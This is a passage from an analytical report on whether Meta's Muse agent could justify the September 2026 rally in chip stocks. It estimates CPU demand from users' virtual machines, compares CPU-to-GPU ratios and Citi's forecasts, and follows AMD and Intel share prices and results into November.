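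CPU demand had been rising for months before the launch. The research firm SemiAnalysis attributed the rise mainly to AI-assisted programming and to reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and learns from its scores. In May, AMD reported that its server CPU revenue had grown more than 50% in a year and forecast growth of more than 70% for the next quarter, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *AMD CEO Lisa Su Says CPUs Will Match GPUs 1-to-1* (2026). 虎嗅网 reported that AMD also raised its forecast for the server CPU market in 2030 from $120 billion to $220 billion within two months. Much of this was public before Muse existed, so share prices probably already reflected some of it.

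Arm and Meta had developed a data center chip together, which Arm presented in March 2026 as the Arm AGI CPU. The newsletter article *The Dawn of the AGI CPU* identified Meta as the lead partner and reported that Meta would use the processor alongside MTIA, its own line of AI chips. In Arm's description, GPUs or similar chips run the model while the CPU moves data and coordinates the work, much as in the headphone example. The partnership made it plausible that Meta would buy Arm's chip for its agents, but it did not establish that Muse ran on one.

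Meta accounted for about 5.5% of AMD's revenue, or about $2.5 billion a year at the second-quarter pace. AMD's one-day gain in market value, $91 billion, was 36 times that amount.

A fairer comparison uses profit. If AMD again keeps 30 cents of each dollar of sales as profit, it earns about $760 million a year from Meta, which is worth about $31 billion at 41 times earnings. AMD's market value therefore rose in a single day by about three times the value of all its existing business with Meta. For Meta alone to justify the gain, its yearly purchases would have to rise from $2.5 billion to about $9.9 billion and stay there.

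The bulls' case is easier to make if Muse had to account for only the part of AMD's gain that exceeded the sector's rise, roughly $12 billion to $51 billion. On the same assumptions, Meta would then have to buy an extra $1.0 billion to $4.1 billion of AMD's products each year. An increase of that size, about 40% to 160%, is quite possible for a customer expanding so quickly.

However, Meta had already planned to increase its purchases. Futuriom's *CPUs Take Center Stage in AI Earnings* (2026) reported in May that Meta's 6-gigawatt deal with AMD would include two new kinds of CPU, Venice and Verano. AMD designed Verano partly for AI agents. Some of the processors that investors hoped Muse would require may therefore have been part of a deal they had known about for months. Muse would add to AMD's value only if it led Meta to buy more, or sooner, than it had planned.

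### Implicator's objection

On 22 September, the day after the rally, Implicator pointed out that neither Meta's launch material nor the day's reporting specified how much CPU capacity Muse used or whose processors ran it. Published estimates ranged from 4 to 40 CPUs per GPU, and none was based on Muse. Investors had added tens of billions of dollars to the value of three companies without knowing the size of the demand or which of the three would supply it.

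Meta's documents support the first part of this objection. Sheasha wrote only that each virtual machine had "enough storage, CPU, and memory to do real work". Meta's launch announcement gave neither a number of processors nor a manufacturer. The documents were meant to explain what the product did and how Meta protected users' data, so the omission isn't suspicious, but it left investors without a figure they could use to estimate demand for processors.

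Whose processors ran Muse matters just as much to shareholders, because Meta had several ways to get CPUs. Huafu Securities noted that Meta had already installed millions of AMD's EPYC server processors. Meta had also agreed in April to use tens of millions of cores (the units that do a CPU's work) of Graviton, a processor that Amazon designs and rents out through its cloud business. TheWhiteBox's *The time of the CPU has come* described a further deal for Meta to buy CPU-only servers from Nvidia.

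| Processor | Meta's arrangement | Who would earn from it |
|---|---|---|
| AMD EPYC | Millions installed, more planned | AMD |
| Arm AGI CPU | Lead partner | Arm |
| Amazon Graviton | Tens of millions of cores under contract | Amazon, and Arm through royalties |
| Nvidia CPU servers | Purchase agreed | Nvidia, and Arm through royalties |

Arm would earn something from three of the four, though a royalty is worth far less than the sale of a chip. AMD would benefit from only one. Intel is not in the table, but it could gain indirectly if Meta took most of AMD's output and other customers turned to Intel. At first, that gain would come mainly from higher prices.

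Implicator's objection does not show that Muse needed few CPUs, because demand could have been very high without anyone having measured it. Investors often have to act before they have good data. The bulls could also reply that they were paying for the agent's future use, which could not have been measured in September. But to forecast processor demand from that use, they would still need to know how much processor capacity each user takes up, and that figure was missing too.

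### From 4 to 40 CPUs per GPU

It is unclear who produced the figures of 4 and 40 or what workloads they had in mind, so both are hard to apply to Muse. Chip companies and analysts who specified a workload gave much lower ratios.

In April, Tan told investors that data centers had gone from one CPU for every eight GPUs to one for every four, and that he expected the numbers to become equal "or even better", according to TrendForce's *All Eyes on CPU*. On the same call, Intel's finance chief, David Zinsner, gave separate figures for different kinds of work. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, expected about one CPU per GPU as agents spread. Analysts at Bank of America made a similar forecast in August, according to 许's *代理AI时代，CPU要和GPU“1:1”？*. The next table converts these ratios to CPUs per GPU.

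| Estimate | Workload | CPUs per GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Red Hat | Data centers of the training era | 0.13 to 0.25 |
| Zinsner | Training models | 0.13 to 0.14 |
| Zinsner | Inference | 0.25 to 0.33 |
| Bank of America | Training models | 0.25 |
| Bank of America | Inference | 0.5 |
| Bank of America | Agents | About 1 |
| Su | AI's next phase, with many agents | About 1 |
| Low end of the range Implicator cited | Unclear | 4 |
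| High end of the range Implicator cited | Unclear | 40 |

Even the low end of Implicator's range is four times what Su expected, and she had good reason to be optimistic about CPUs. Part of the gap might come from different units. Some server CPUs have 128 cores, so a data center with one of them for each GPU has 128 cores per GPU. An estimate that counted cores would be much higher than one that counted processors. Ratios are also easy to reverse. Tan's "1 to 4" means a quarter of a CPU for each GPU, but someone who reversed it would get four CPUs per GPU, 16 times as many.

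Even a correct ratio of CPUs to GPUs would not give the number of CPUs, because Meta had not published how many GPUs Muse used. The range of 4 to 40 CPUs per GPU implies 40,000 to 400,000 CPUs if Muse used 10,000 GPUs, and 200,000 to 2 million if it used 50,000.

The ratio can also change without anyone buying a CPU. If Meta served its Muse users with 10,000 CPUs and 10,000 GPUs, then replaced the GPUs with ones twice as fast, it would need only 5,000 GPUs for the same users. The ratio would double from one CPU per GPU to two, but AMD, Intel and Arm would have sold no additional CPUs. A higher ratio may therefore reflect either more CPU sales or faster GPUs.

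Another difficulty is that data centers use CPUs for two jobs. 虎嗅网 distinguishes host CPUs, which sit in GPU servers and keep the GPUs supplied with data, from what it calls agentic CPUs, which run the agents' tools and files. A CPU-to-GPU ratio works well for host CPUs because their number depends on the number of GPUs, but the number of agentic CPUs depends on how many agents are running and what they are doing. Bank of America expected each group to be worth about $90 billion a year by 2030.

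AMD's *Agentic AI Changes the CPU/GPU Equation* warns customers against simply adding more CPUs to their GPU servers and recommends separate racks of CPU servers for agents. AMD sells such racks, so the advice is in its interest, but the headphone example supports it because hundreds of price checks may need no GPU. *AMD puts 32,768 CPU cores in a rack built for AI agents* (Stan, 2026) describes AMD's Helion rack, which has as many cores as 256 processors with 128 cores each. AMD promotes the rack by the number of agents it can run per watt, a measure that leaves out GPUs.

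### What a measurement would need

A better estimate starts from Muse's users. The first step is to find how many physical cores their virtual machines need at the busiest time of day:

Cores needed = users × share active at once × vCPUs per user ÷ vCPUs per physical core

The last term measures oversubscription, which means assigning virtual machines more total processor capacity than the server has, because few use their allotment at the same time. If Meta assigns four vCPUs to each core, it needs a quarter as many cores as it would with one. The share active at once counts only machines that are switched on. Oversubscription then allows for the time those machines spend waiting, for example for a reply from the model.

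The second step turns cores into purchases:

New CPUs = (cores needed + cores for browsers − spare cores Meta already has) ÷ cores per CPU

The table below applies the first formula to 10 million users with two vCPUs each and converts the result to CPUs with 128 cores. It leaves out browsers and spare capacity for now. All the inputs are illustrative.

| Share active at once | vCPUs per core | Cores needed | CPUs needed |
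|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 20 million | About 156,000 |
| 30% | 4 | 1.5 million | About 11,700 |
| 10% | 8 | 250,000 | About 2,000 |

The highest result is 80 times the lowest, although both assume the same number of users and the same size of machine. If each CPU cost Meta $10,000, the bill would range from about $20 million to $1.6 billion, or from about $200 million to $16 billion with 100 million users. AMD's full one-day gain required about $7.4 billion of extra sales every year, so only the upper part of the second range would come close. Even then, the sales would continue only if Meta kept adding users or giving them larger machines, because servers last for several years.

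Memory may limit how many of these virtual machines Meta can run on each server. At eight vCPUs per core, a server with one 128-core processor would hold 512 of them. If each had 8 gigabytes of memory, together they could use about 4 terabytes. Meta could reclaim memory that the machines were not using, as XenoSpectrum noted, but a server can run out of memory long before its processor is busy. Meta would then have to buy more servers, along with their CPUs, even though it did not need the extra processor time.

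The browser machines need a separate calculation because people use them for only part of a task. If 2% of the 10 million users had a browser open at once, with two vCPUs per browser and four vCPUs per core, Meta would need about 780 more CPUs. This would add little to the middle row of the table, but the number would be much larger if people used Muse mostly for shopping and travel bookings, which involve a lot of browsing.

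Spare capacity could change the answer most. The 156,000 CPUs in the top row are less than a tenth of the millions of EPYC processors that Meta had already installed. Those processors ran Facebook, Instagram and Meta's other services, but few companies use all of their servers all of the time. Meta's contract with Amazon also covered at least as many cores as the top row requires, although Meta intended them for its agents in general. If Muse ran mostly on processors that Meta already owned or had arranged to rent, its early growth would have brought AMD, Intel and Arm very few new orders.

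Meta also had an incentive to limit Muse's demand for processors. Muse is free for most uses, so each busy virtual machine costs Meta money it may never recover from the user. Meta could switch off idle machines, limit how often free users' scheduled jobs run, or reserve larger machines for subscribers. A forecast based on how people would like to use Muse could therefore be too high even if the agent became extremely popular.

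Outsiders could measure only one of these quantities themselves, the number of cores in the virtual machine that Meta had assigned to them. Within days of the rally, testers had found two cores on Muse's machines (Roach, 2026, *Meta Muse runs agents on AMD EPYC Turin hosts with two cores*), while OpenAI's similar agent appeared to get nine (Downing, 2026, *Geekbench 7 results suggest OpenAI’s dots agent runs on nine-core AMD EPYC*). Investors depended on Meta for the share of users active at once, the degree of oversubscription and the spare capacity.

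## What was later found about Muse's use of processors

Anyone with a Muse account could inspect the virtual machine, because the agent runs terminal commands for its user. By 25 September, several people had asked it to list the machine's processors, memory and storage. The results showed the number of vCPUs per user, one of the figures investors had lacked, and whose processors some of the machines ran on.

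### The machines that users examined

Two of the accounts came from Rohan Adwankar and a blogger named Cygankiewicz, and XenoSpectrum compared their findings with Meta's technical documents. Adwankar and Cygankiewicz both found two vCPUs and 7.7 GiB (about 8.3 GB) of memory. Adwankar also found about 100 GB of permanent storage. The machines had no visible GPU.

Roach identified the physical processor as AMD's EPYC 9D25, a 128-core server chip from Turin, the generation before Venice. Each core can run two streams of instructions, called threads, at once, for a total of 256. Cloud companies usually count one thread as one vCPU, so the "two cores" in early reports may have been a single physical core, or less if other users shared it.

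Muse's machine was not unusual for an agent. In his blog post *Muse's mission*, Reece (2026) pointed out that OpenAI's ChatGPT Work also gave people an 8 GB server when they used it from a phone, but that hardly anyone knew. Adwankar's *The box an agent runs in* had examined Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code and an assistant from the startup Instinct. A dash in the table marks a figure that these accounts do not give.

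| Agent | vCPUs | Memory | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse | 2 | 7.7 GiB | About 100 GB |
| Instinct | 2 | 1.9 GB | 29 GB |
| ChatGPT Work | – | 8 GB | – |
| Claude Code | – | – | 256 GB |

Reece blamed OpenAI's poor marketing for the lack of attention. By the time investors rushed to buy shares in CPU makers, at least one large company was already giving its users cloud machines of about the same size. Muse made the idea famous and might bring it to many more people, but some of the processor demand that investors noticed in September had existed since the summer.

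### What a user can't see from inside

A virtual machine shows its user how many vCPUs it has, but not how many other virtual machines share its hardware. Meta could put 128 of these machines on one EPYC 9D25 or several times as many, and the command that counts processors would return "2" either way. A user might notice slower work at busy times, but would struggle to tell whether the cause was a crowded processor, a slow website or a busy model.

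XenoSpectrum stressed that the figures came from only a few accounts and were not an official specification. As of late September, Meta had not published a guaranteed minimum, expected performance at busy times, or any difference between free and paid plans. It could change the size of the machines at any time. The host processor is just as uncertain, because Meta had several kinds of server and did not have to run every Muse account on the same kind.

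The browser and the language model run outside the user's machine, as Meta had explained. Adwankar saw his machine connect to another virtual machine when it needed a browser. The model almost certainly would not fit on a user's machine. NVIDIA (2026) described Muse Spark Open, a related Meta model for coding, as having 816 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. At one byte each, they would take up 816 GB, about 100 times the memory of a user's machine. Storing each in half a byte, a common way to shrink a model, would still take about 50 times the machine's memory.

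Meta also uses part of each virtual machine for its own software. Sheasha described two separate areas, one for the agent and the user's files and another for security services that check outgoing traffic, hold passwords and record the agent's work. One of these services uses additional AI models to inspect the main model's inputs and outputs. A count of the main model's calls therefore leaves out some of the computing that each request requires.

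The two vCPUs are best understood as the size of one user's workspace, where Muse runs scripts and handles files. The figure helps estimate how many CPUs do this work, but it covers only part of Muse's CPU use and none of its GPU use.

### Machines that can be switched off

Muse's need for processors depends heavily on whether Meta shuts down idle machines.

Claude Code's machines do shut down when idle. Adwankar found that the host ends all programs on an idle machine but keeps the user's disk. When the user sends another message, the host starts a new machine and attaches the old disk, and the user experiences one continuous conversation. The new machine began running in about 0.43 seconds and had the agent's software ready in about 6.4 seconds.

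Muse appears to have the parts it would need to work this way. Adwankar watched Meta replace his virtual machine during a system update and reconnect his permanent storage to the new one, according to XenoSpectrum. He also found that his machine returned unused memory to the physical server. Engineers build that feature so that they can allocate more memory to virtual machines than the server has, which suggests that Meta meant to run many of them on each server. Neither observation establishes how often Meta switches off idle machines. Scheduled jobs make switching them off more complicated, because something has to wake the machine when a job is due.

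A sleeping virtual machine can use almost no processor time. Unikraft's *Cramming 1M (Scaled to Zero) Virtual Machines in a Single Box* describes an attempt to hold a million stopped virtual machines on one ordinary server and wake any of them in under 10 milliseconds. Unikraft sells this technology, and its test machines may differ from Muse's.

Storage is different because Meta has to keep people's files while their machines are off. If 100 million users were each allotted 100 GB, the total would be 10 exabytes (10 billion gigabytes). Most people would fill only a little of their space, and Meta would not need to buy disks for the rest. The money would go to makers of disks and memory chips, not to AMD, Intel or Arm.

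### Fewer than a million daily users

Muse was still small when investors were getting excited about its processor needs. In a 25 September headline linked from 龙's article, the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn reported that the agent had fewer than a million daily users. The headline also mentioned degraded service, failing agents and a shortage of computing power.

A million machines with two vCPUs each would occupy about 7,800 chips with 256 threads each, if all the machines ran at once and none shared a thread. Meta had already installed millions of AMD's server processors, so this would be less than 1% of them. The number of daily users leaves out people who have scheduled jobs running but don't open the app that day. But even five million machines running at once would have needed only about 39,000 chips.

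Muse's failures are therefore unlikely to have been caused by Meta running out of CPUs. Meta may have set aside too few servers or GPUs for Muse, or the software that coordinates the agents may have been unable to keep up. Cygankiewicz's post, *I stress-tested Meta Muse until its agent control plane started timing out*, fits the last explanation. A control plane is the software that directs the machines and their tasks, and it can become a bottleneck while the processors it manages are mostly idle.

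The failures were ambiguous for investors. They showed that people wanted to use Muse more than the service could handle, which was encouraging for anyone who expected growth. But Meta did not necessarily need to buy CPUs, because if the bottleneck was in software, it could fix the problem without ordering any chips.

Four days later Wallstreetcn reported in another headline that demand from Muse had reached the CPU market and that delivery times had risen to 25 to 30 weeks. Chips ordered on 29 September would have arrived between late March and late April 2027. Waits that long are good evidence that CPUs were scarce, as Intel's chief executive had also indicated.

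They are much weaker evidence about Muse, which was three weeks old. A product that needed perhaps 8,000 processors could hardly have caused a shortage throughout an industry that sells to every large cloud company. Meta might have had more effect by placing large orders in advance for the users it hoped to attract. Still, CPU demand began rising months before Muse, and that is a simpler explanation for most of the wait.

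New processors would not arrive until March, so Meta had to deal with the problem in September by moving Muse onto servers it already owned or renting capacity from others. If Muse did lead to new CPU orders, chip makers would receive much of the revenue in 2027.

### Citi's estimate of 6 October

Citi estimated how many GPUs Muse would need if it became very popular. It assumed that a typical user makes four simple requests and sets 12 agent tasks a day, according to 龙. One such task might be to find a restaurant, check a calendar and draft an invitation. At about eight model calls per task, the agent tasks alone would require about 96 calls a day.

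Citi estimated from this that each user needs about 0.002 of a GPU like those in Nvidia's GB200 systems, so one GPU can serve about 500 people. Those 500 people would make about 50,000 calls a day, or one every 1.7 seconds on average. Someone who only chats would need an eighth to a quarter as much GPU capacity.

Citi estimated that Muse would need between 200,000 and 390,000 GPUs to serve 100 million daily users. The low end is based on 0.002 GPUs per user, and the high end on almost twice that. If Meta bought all of them from Nvidia, Nvidia would receive a one-time $7 billion to $19 billion. These figures imply a price of roughly $35,000 to $49,000 per GPU.

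The weakest assumption is probably that the average user sets 12 agent tasks a day, which is a lot, especially for people who downloaded a free app out of curiosity. If the average user set three tasks a day and made the same four simple requests, daily model calls per user would fall from about 100 to 28. GPU needs would probably fall roughly in proportion, to about 56,000 at the low end. Heavier users could raise the total, for example by having Muse run several sub-agents for hours.

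Citi gave only general ratios for CPUs. Its analysts expected one CPU for every eight GPUs in training and one for every four in inference, with a move toward one or more per GPU as agents spread. At one CPU per GPU, Citi's GPU estimate would imply 200,000 to 390,000 CPUs for 100 million Muse users. That number can be checked by starting from the machines that people examined in September.

### Processors for 100 million users

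If each user has two vCPUs and each vCPU gets its own thread, 128 users fill an EPYC 9D25. A hundred million users would then need about 780,000 chips. The table repeats the calculation with a tenth of the users active at once and with fourfold oversubscription (four vCPUs per thread). Its costs are based on an assumed price of $10,000 per chip, as in the earlier illustration, but a customer as large as Meta may pay much less.

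| Share active at once | vCPUs per thread | Chips needed | Cost at $10,000 per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 780,000 | $7.8 billion |
| 100% | 4 | 195,000 | $2.0 billion |
| 10% | 1 | 78,000 | $0.8 billion |
| 10% | 4 | 20,000 | $0.2 billion |

These are illustrations, not forecasts, and all of them describe a service at least 100 times larger than Muse was in late September. The first row would require Meta to keep a machine running day and night for every user and never share a thread between users, which would be very wasteful.

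Citi's assumptions about user behavior make 10% a reasonable guess for the share of users active at once. If each of the 12 daily tasks kept a machine busy for five minutes, the average user would use one for an hour a day, or about 4% of the time. People tend to be active at similar hours, so the peak might be two or three times the average. If each task took 20 minutes, the average would be about 17%, and the peak could easily reach 40%.

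Fourfold oversubscription is harder to judge. It works well when machines spend most of their time waiting for the model or a web page, and badly when many users compile code at once. Memory might also run out before processor time does. Adwankar observed unused memory being returned, which would help, but nobody outside Meta knows by how much.

The table also leaves out browsers. If 2% of users had one open at the busiest time, as in the earlier illustration, the number of chips in the two lower rows would rise by about a fifth.

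### The ratios of 1, 4 and 40

The next table applies the same test to three of the CPU-to-GPU ratios quoted around the time of the rally, using Citi's low figure of 200,000 GPUs. The last column divides the total CPU threads among 100 million users, to show how large a machine each person could have if all the machines ran at once without sharing threads.

| CPUs per GPU | Chips needed | Cost at $10,000 per chip | vCPUs available per user |
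|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200,000 | $2 billion | 0.5 |
| 4 | 800,000 | $8 billion | 2 |
| 40 | 8 million | $80 billion | 20 |

The ratio of 4, the low end of the range that Implicator cited, almost exactly matches the wasteful case, in which every user has two vCPUs that are always on. A ratio of 1 would be enough if all users were active and Meta put four vCPUs on each thread, or if about a quarter of users were active and Meta put one vCPU on each thread.

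A ratio of 40 processors per GPU is implausibly high for the machines that people found. It would give every user 20 vCPUs around the clock, ten times what Muse gave them, and the processors would cost 1.7 times AMD's yearly sales at the second-quarter pace. The ratio becomes plausible if it counts cores instead of whole processors, so a mix-up between the two could explain it. Forty cores for each of 200,000 GPUs would be 8 million cores, or 62,500 chips with 128 cores each. That is close to the 78,000 chips needed if 10% of users are active and nobody shares a thread.

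The ratio is much lower in the first table's least CPU-intensive case, which assumes 10% of users are active and four vCPUs per thread. Meta would then need 20,000 CPUs for 200,000 GPUs, or one for every ten, which is fewer CPUs per GPU than Citi assumes for training. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the bulls, because the 20,000 CPUs only run users' machines and the GPU servers also contain CPUs. With one host CPU for every four GPUs, the total would be 70,000, but an ordinary chatbot running on the same number of GPUs would also need the 50,000 host CPUs.

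These comparisons also suggest that investors may have been wrong to expect the largest gains to come from CPUs. At 100 million users, Citi estimates a GPU bill of at least $7 billion, while the CPU bill exceeds $2 billion only if Meta shares its processors very little. AMD also sells GPUs, and Meta had already agreed to buy many of them, so AMD might gain more from Muse's demand for GPUs than from its demand for CPUs. Intel and Arm have less to gain from GPU demand.

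### Who would receive the orders

The tested machines ran on an AMD EPYC chip, which partly answered the question of whose processors Muse used. Intel's and Arm's shares had risen more than AMD's on 21 September, but the few machines that people examined offered no direct evidence to support those gains. Both companies could still benefit indirectly.

The discovery also did not show that AMD had made new sales. Turin was not AMD's newest design, and Meta may have owned those servers before it launched Muse. AMD described Meta as a lead customer for its next generation, Venice, and as a partner in designing complete AI systems with GPUs, CPUs and networking equipment. Investors can't tell how much Muse added to Meta's planned purchases.

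Some reports treated Meta's existing agreements as proof that the new demand had arrived. 中财网's *Muse引爆个人Agent革命 CPU需求进入爆发拐点* (2026) cited the contract for tens of millions of Graviton cores and the millions of installed EPYC processors as evidence that CPU capacity was expanding. It named AMD, Intel, Nvidia, Arm and Amazon as the main beneficiaries. The capacity was real, but Meta had signed the Graviton contract in April, five months before the launch.

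Muse might run largely on processors that Meta already owned or rented. If Meta instead bought every processor new from AMD, AMD would receive $7.8 billion in the most expensive case. AMD's one-day gain in market value required about $7.4 billion in extra sales every year, so that amount would cover little more than one year. If Meta replaced the servers every five years, its purchases would average about $1.6 billion a year, enough to justify the smallest estimates of the part of AMD's gain that the sector's rise does not explain. In the cheapest case, the average would be only about $40 million a year.

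### Whether Meta can afford the machines

Meta has a strong financial incentive to share processors among users. A machine with two dedicated threads uses $78 worth of a $10,000 chip. If a tenth of users are active and each thread supports four vCPUs, the cost falls to about $2 per user. GPUs add $70 to $190 per user, based on Citi's estimate, not counting electricity, buildings and staff.

At Meta's Connect conference on 23 September, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that Muse would be free up to a large amount of use and that Meta expected to earn a small fee on transactions, according to Reece. If the fee were 1%, a user would have to spend $7,000 through Muse for the fees to cover $70 worth of GPUs. That is $1,400 a year over five years, or $3,800 a year at the high end of Citi's range. Amazon has refused to let Muse shop in its store, which makes either total harder to reach.

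Meta can afford to lose money on a new product for years, and it may value the customers more than the fees. But if revenue is lower than expected, the company will have more reason to ration processor time, which would reduce demand for CPUs without reducing the number of users.

### Muse and the wider market for agents

The best defense of the September buyers is Citi's view that Muse was only the first of many such products. Citi expected yearly spending on CPUs to grow from $29 billion in 2025 to $300 billion in 2030, with agents accounting for 52% of the total. Because Meta was one of AMD's largest server customers, Citi named AMD as the main beneficiary and raised its AMD share price target to $800.

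Citi's forecast implies sales of $156 billion a year (52 percent of $300 billion), well above the roughly $90 billion that Bank of America expected for the same kind of processor. At $10,000 per chip, that is 15.6 million CPUs a year. If every user had a machine like Muse's, always on and sharing nothing, those chips would serve 2 billion people. If only a tenth of users were active at once, the same chips would serve 20 billion, more than twice the world's population.

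Higher chip prices would narrow the gap, but consumer agents like the Muse of September 2026 can't account for a market of that size. Citi's forecast makes more sense if businesses run large numbers of agents that write software, analyze data and test their own work all day, on machines much bigger than two vCPUs. Businesses may well do this, and demand from programming was already growing quickly before Muse. An investor who bought AMD on that expectation had a stronger case than one who bought it because of Muse's downloads.

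## Share prices and company results after the rally

AMD climbed to a new record by 6 October, but Arm lost much of its gain within days of the rally. It fell 8.5% to $304.35 on Thursday 24 September, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Arm leads Wednesday's losers with an 8.5% drop* (2026), which has the right date but the wrong weekday. That left Arm 6% below its close on the day of the rally and about $29 above its price before the rally. A fall of about the same size on Monday 28 September probably erased most of the remaining gain. Intel also fell that Monday, by about $7, but was back near its 21 September price by the end of the month.

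### Prices from September to November

The table covers AMD, Intel and the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index. Figures marked "about" are intraday prices or estimates based on reported percentage changes and market values. A dash marks a price missing from the reports.

| Date in 2026 | AMD | Intel | Chip index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 September | $615.52 | About $121 | About 12,430 |
| 30 September | About $602 | About $120 | – |
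| 6 October | $649.42 | – | – |
| 29 October | About $566 | $92.07 | – |
| 30 October | About $497 | About $65 | – |
| 4 November | $488.78 | About $58 | About 10,270 |
| 5 November | $404.40 | About $52 | 9,011 |
| 13 November | $535.83 | – | – |
| 24 November | $413.27 | – | – |

AMD's shares closed at their highest price of the year on 6 October, according to International Business Times' *AMD Stock Tumbles 8% For A Second Straight Day* (2026). Testers had already reported how small Muse's virtual machines were, but this evidently hadn't deterred investors from buying AMD.

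October went badly for both companies. Wheatley (2026) noted in *Intel shares plummet more than 20% following weak guidance* that investors were worrying again about how much the technology industry was spending on AI. Intel's shares fell 23% between the end of September and 29 October, before the company had reported results.

### Intel's results

Intel reported third-quarter results after the market closed on 29 October. Revenue rose 21% to $16.51 billion. Sales of data center and AI chips rose 78% to $7.3 billion, the fastest growth in 15 years, according to Xinhua's *Intel Q3 revenue rises 21 pct, net income falls 18 pct* (2026). But revenue from Intel's PC business, which was still larger, fell 5% to $8.1 billion.

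Intel's fourth-quarter forecast caused its shares to fall nearly 30% the next day, their worst day in 52 years according to TechSpot's *Intel stock plunges nearly 30%, its worst day in 52 years* (2026). Intel expected revenue of $15 billion to $16 billion. Wheatley and MarketWatch's *Why Intel's stock is sinking toward its worst day in decades* (2026) both reported that analysts had expected $17.1 billion. Martin's *Intel Hits 15-Year Data Center Growth Record* (2026) put the analysts' average at $15.61 billion, but a forecast that close to expectations would hardly have caused such a large fall. During trading, MarketWatch put the potential loss at $140 billion, twice what Intel had gained on 21 September.

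The forecast was weak because Intel expected its PC sales to fall by 20%, or about $1.6 billion, from the previous quarter. At the midpoint of the forecast, total revenue would fall by only about $1 billion, so Intel expected the rest of the company to grow by roughly $600 million, despite an October explosion that killed two workers at an Intel factory in Israel. Intel expected the resulting shutdown to cost it about $600 million in revenue over two quarters.

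Lip-Bu Tan, Intel's chief executive, told investors he was disappointed that the company had not met strong demand for its processors. Martin (2026), in *Intel’s CEO Is ‘Disappointed’ It Couldn’t Meet ‘Strong’ CPU Demand*, identified AI agents as one big driver of that demand. Tan spoke more generally of "extremely high AI-driven demand" and gave three reasons why Intel could not meet it. One of Intel's manufacturing processes was still too slow and produced too many faulty chips, the industry was short of a material used in chip packaging, and the Israeli factory had shut down.

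An executive at a company that builds systems with Intel's chips told Martin that he had not seen the shortages himself and that his business customers were not yet building data centers for the kind of agents that need one CPU per GPU. He thought the largest cloud companies were taking whatever Intel could make, so the demand was real but came from a few very large buyers.

Investors who bought Intel on 21 September for its server processors were also buying a PC business that the AI boom was hurting. AI data centers had made memory chips scarce and expensive, which raised the price of PCs and led people to buy fewer of them.

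### AMD's results

AMD's results, published on 3 November, beat analysts' expectations. Most of the figures below come from 24/7 Wall St.'s *AMD Data Center Revenue Nearly Doubles as MI450 Ramp Drives Record Q3* (2026).

| Third quarter of 2026 | AMD's figure | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $13.38 billion | $13.08 billion expected |
| Adjusted earnings per share | $2.09 | $1.94 expected |
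| Data center revenue | $8.55 billion | Up 97% in a year |
| Gaming revenue | $773 million | Down 40% in a year |
| Free cash flow | $554 million | $1.9 billion a year earlier |
| Forecast revenue, fourth quarter | About $17 billion | Up about 27% from the third quarter |

AMD's data center revenue rose by about $1.9 billion from the second quarter, roughly as much as its total revenue did. The segment includes both server CPUs and AI GPUs, so the figure doesn't show how much of the growth came from CPUs. 24/7 Wall St. credited the new MI450 GPUs and continued demand for EPYC server processors. The GPUs probably matter more to the fourth-quarter forecast, because Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle were already running work on the first Helios racks. In September, a possible delay to Helios had been one of the main risks of owning AMD stock.

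Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, said on the earnings call that AMD had "more demand than we have supply" (Moadel, 2026, *AMD Jumps 8%, Intel and NVIDIA Climb 5% as Chip Stocks Rebound*). That agrees with Tan's account, but neither statement measures what Muse needed. Both companies' quarters ended on 26 September, 18 days after Meta launched the agent, and processors ordered that month would not have arrived until spring. The results therefore can't confirm or refute the argument that drove some of September's buying.

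At the forecast pace of $17 billion a quarter, AMD would sell $68 billion a year, so a market value of $1 trillion would be about 15 times its sales, compared with 22 times at the second-quarter pace. AMD's management also expected revenue to grow by more than 80% in 2027, according to International Business Times. These forecasts gave more support to the price that buyers paid in September, but the shares rose only 1% on the day after the results.

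AMD's weakest figure was free cash flow, which was only $554 million against a reported profit of $2.43 billion, partly because the company was spending more on equipment. Its inventory had also grown 35% in three months, to $11.46 billion, so if customers delay their orders, AMD will have paid for chips it can't yet sell.

### The fall of 5 November

AMD fell 17.3% on Thursday 5 November and closed at $404.40. The 12.2% loss in Hedgeye's post was as of 9:53 that morning. About 70 million shares changed hands, more than twice the usual number, according to *Advanced Micro Devices (NASDAQ:AMD) Stock Price Down 17.3%* (Lincoln, 2026). The Philadelphia Semiconductor Index lost 12.25% in its worst day since March 2020.

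The reported cause was investors' fear that Democrats, who had won the midterm elections that week, would block new data centers, which many towns already opposed. International Business Times' *Semiconductor Plunged in Thursday's Market Rout* (2026) described investors reassessing the whole AI spending boom. Share prices the day before support the political explanation. On 4 November Nvidia fell 6.5%, while Microsoft rose 6.7% and Amazon 6.1%, according to a summary of Jim Cramer's program published by 24/7 Wall St. Cramer said that limits on construction would force the cloud companies to spend less. Lower spending helps those companies and hurts their chip suppliers.

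The index's decline can explain AMD's fall without any bad news about the company itself. With a sensitivity of 1.5 to the index, the value that seemed reasonable for the day of the rally, AMD would have been expected to lose 18.4%, and it lost slightly less.

A low price-to-earnings ratio evidently gave little protection that day. Micron fell 17.5%, and a week later it still traded at only four times its expected earnings, according to Lange (2026), in *Thierry Borgeat Says Chip Stocks Peak Every Two Years*. Those who had called AMD too expensive could still point to Nvidia, which had a much lower ratio than AMD and lost only 9.3%.

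Leveraged funds may have made the fall worse. At 9:46 a.m. in New York, the chip index was down 5.68% and a triple-leveraged fund 18.22%, according to 每日经济新闻's *美股半导体板块遭遇重挫 费城半导体指数跌超5% AMD、闪迪跌逾10%* (2026). Arm was down 9.46%. By the close, the index's loss had more than doubled. A fund that aimed for three times the index's daily move would have lost about 37% and had to sell exposure worth about 74% of the assets it held that morning. However, frightened investors could have caused the later losses on their own.

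AMD recovered quickly at first, climbing roughly 45% in five trading days to about $585 by 12 November. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive that day, and investors initially thought a weaker Nvidia would help its rivals. They changed their minds on 13 November because Nvidia also helped to finance much of the AI industry, as MarketWatch's *AMD and other chip stocks slide* (2026) explained. AMD lost 8.4% that day, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *AI Hardware Stocks Sold Off Hard on November 13, 2026* (2026), and four more large falls followed before the end of the month. On the morning of 25 November it traded at $379.38.

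### Small investors during the fall

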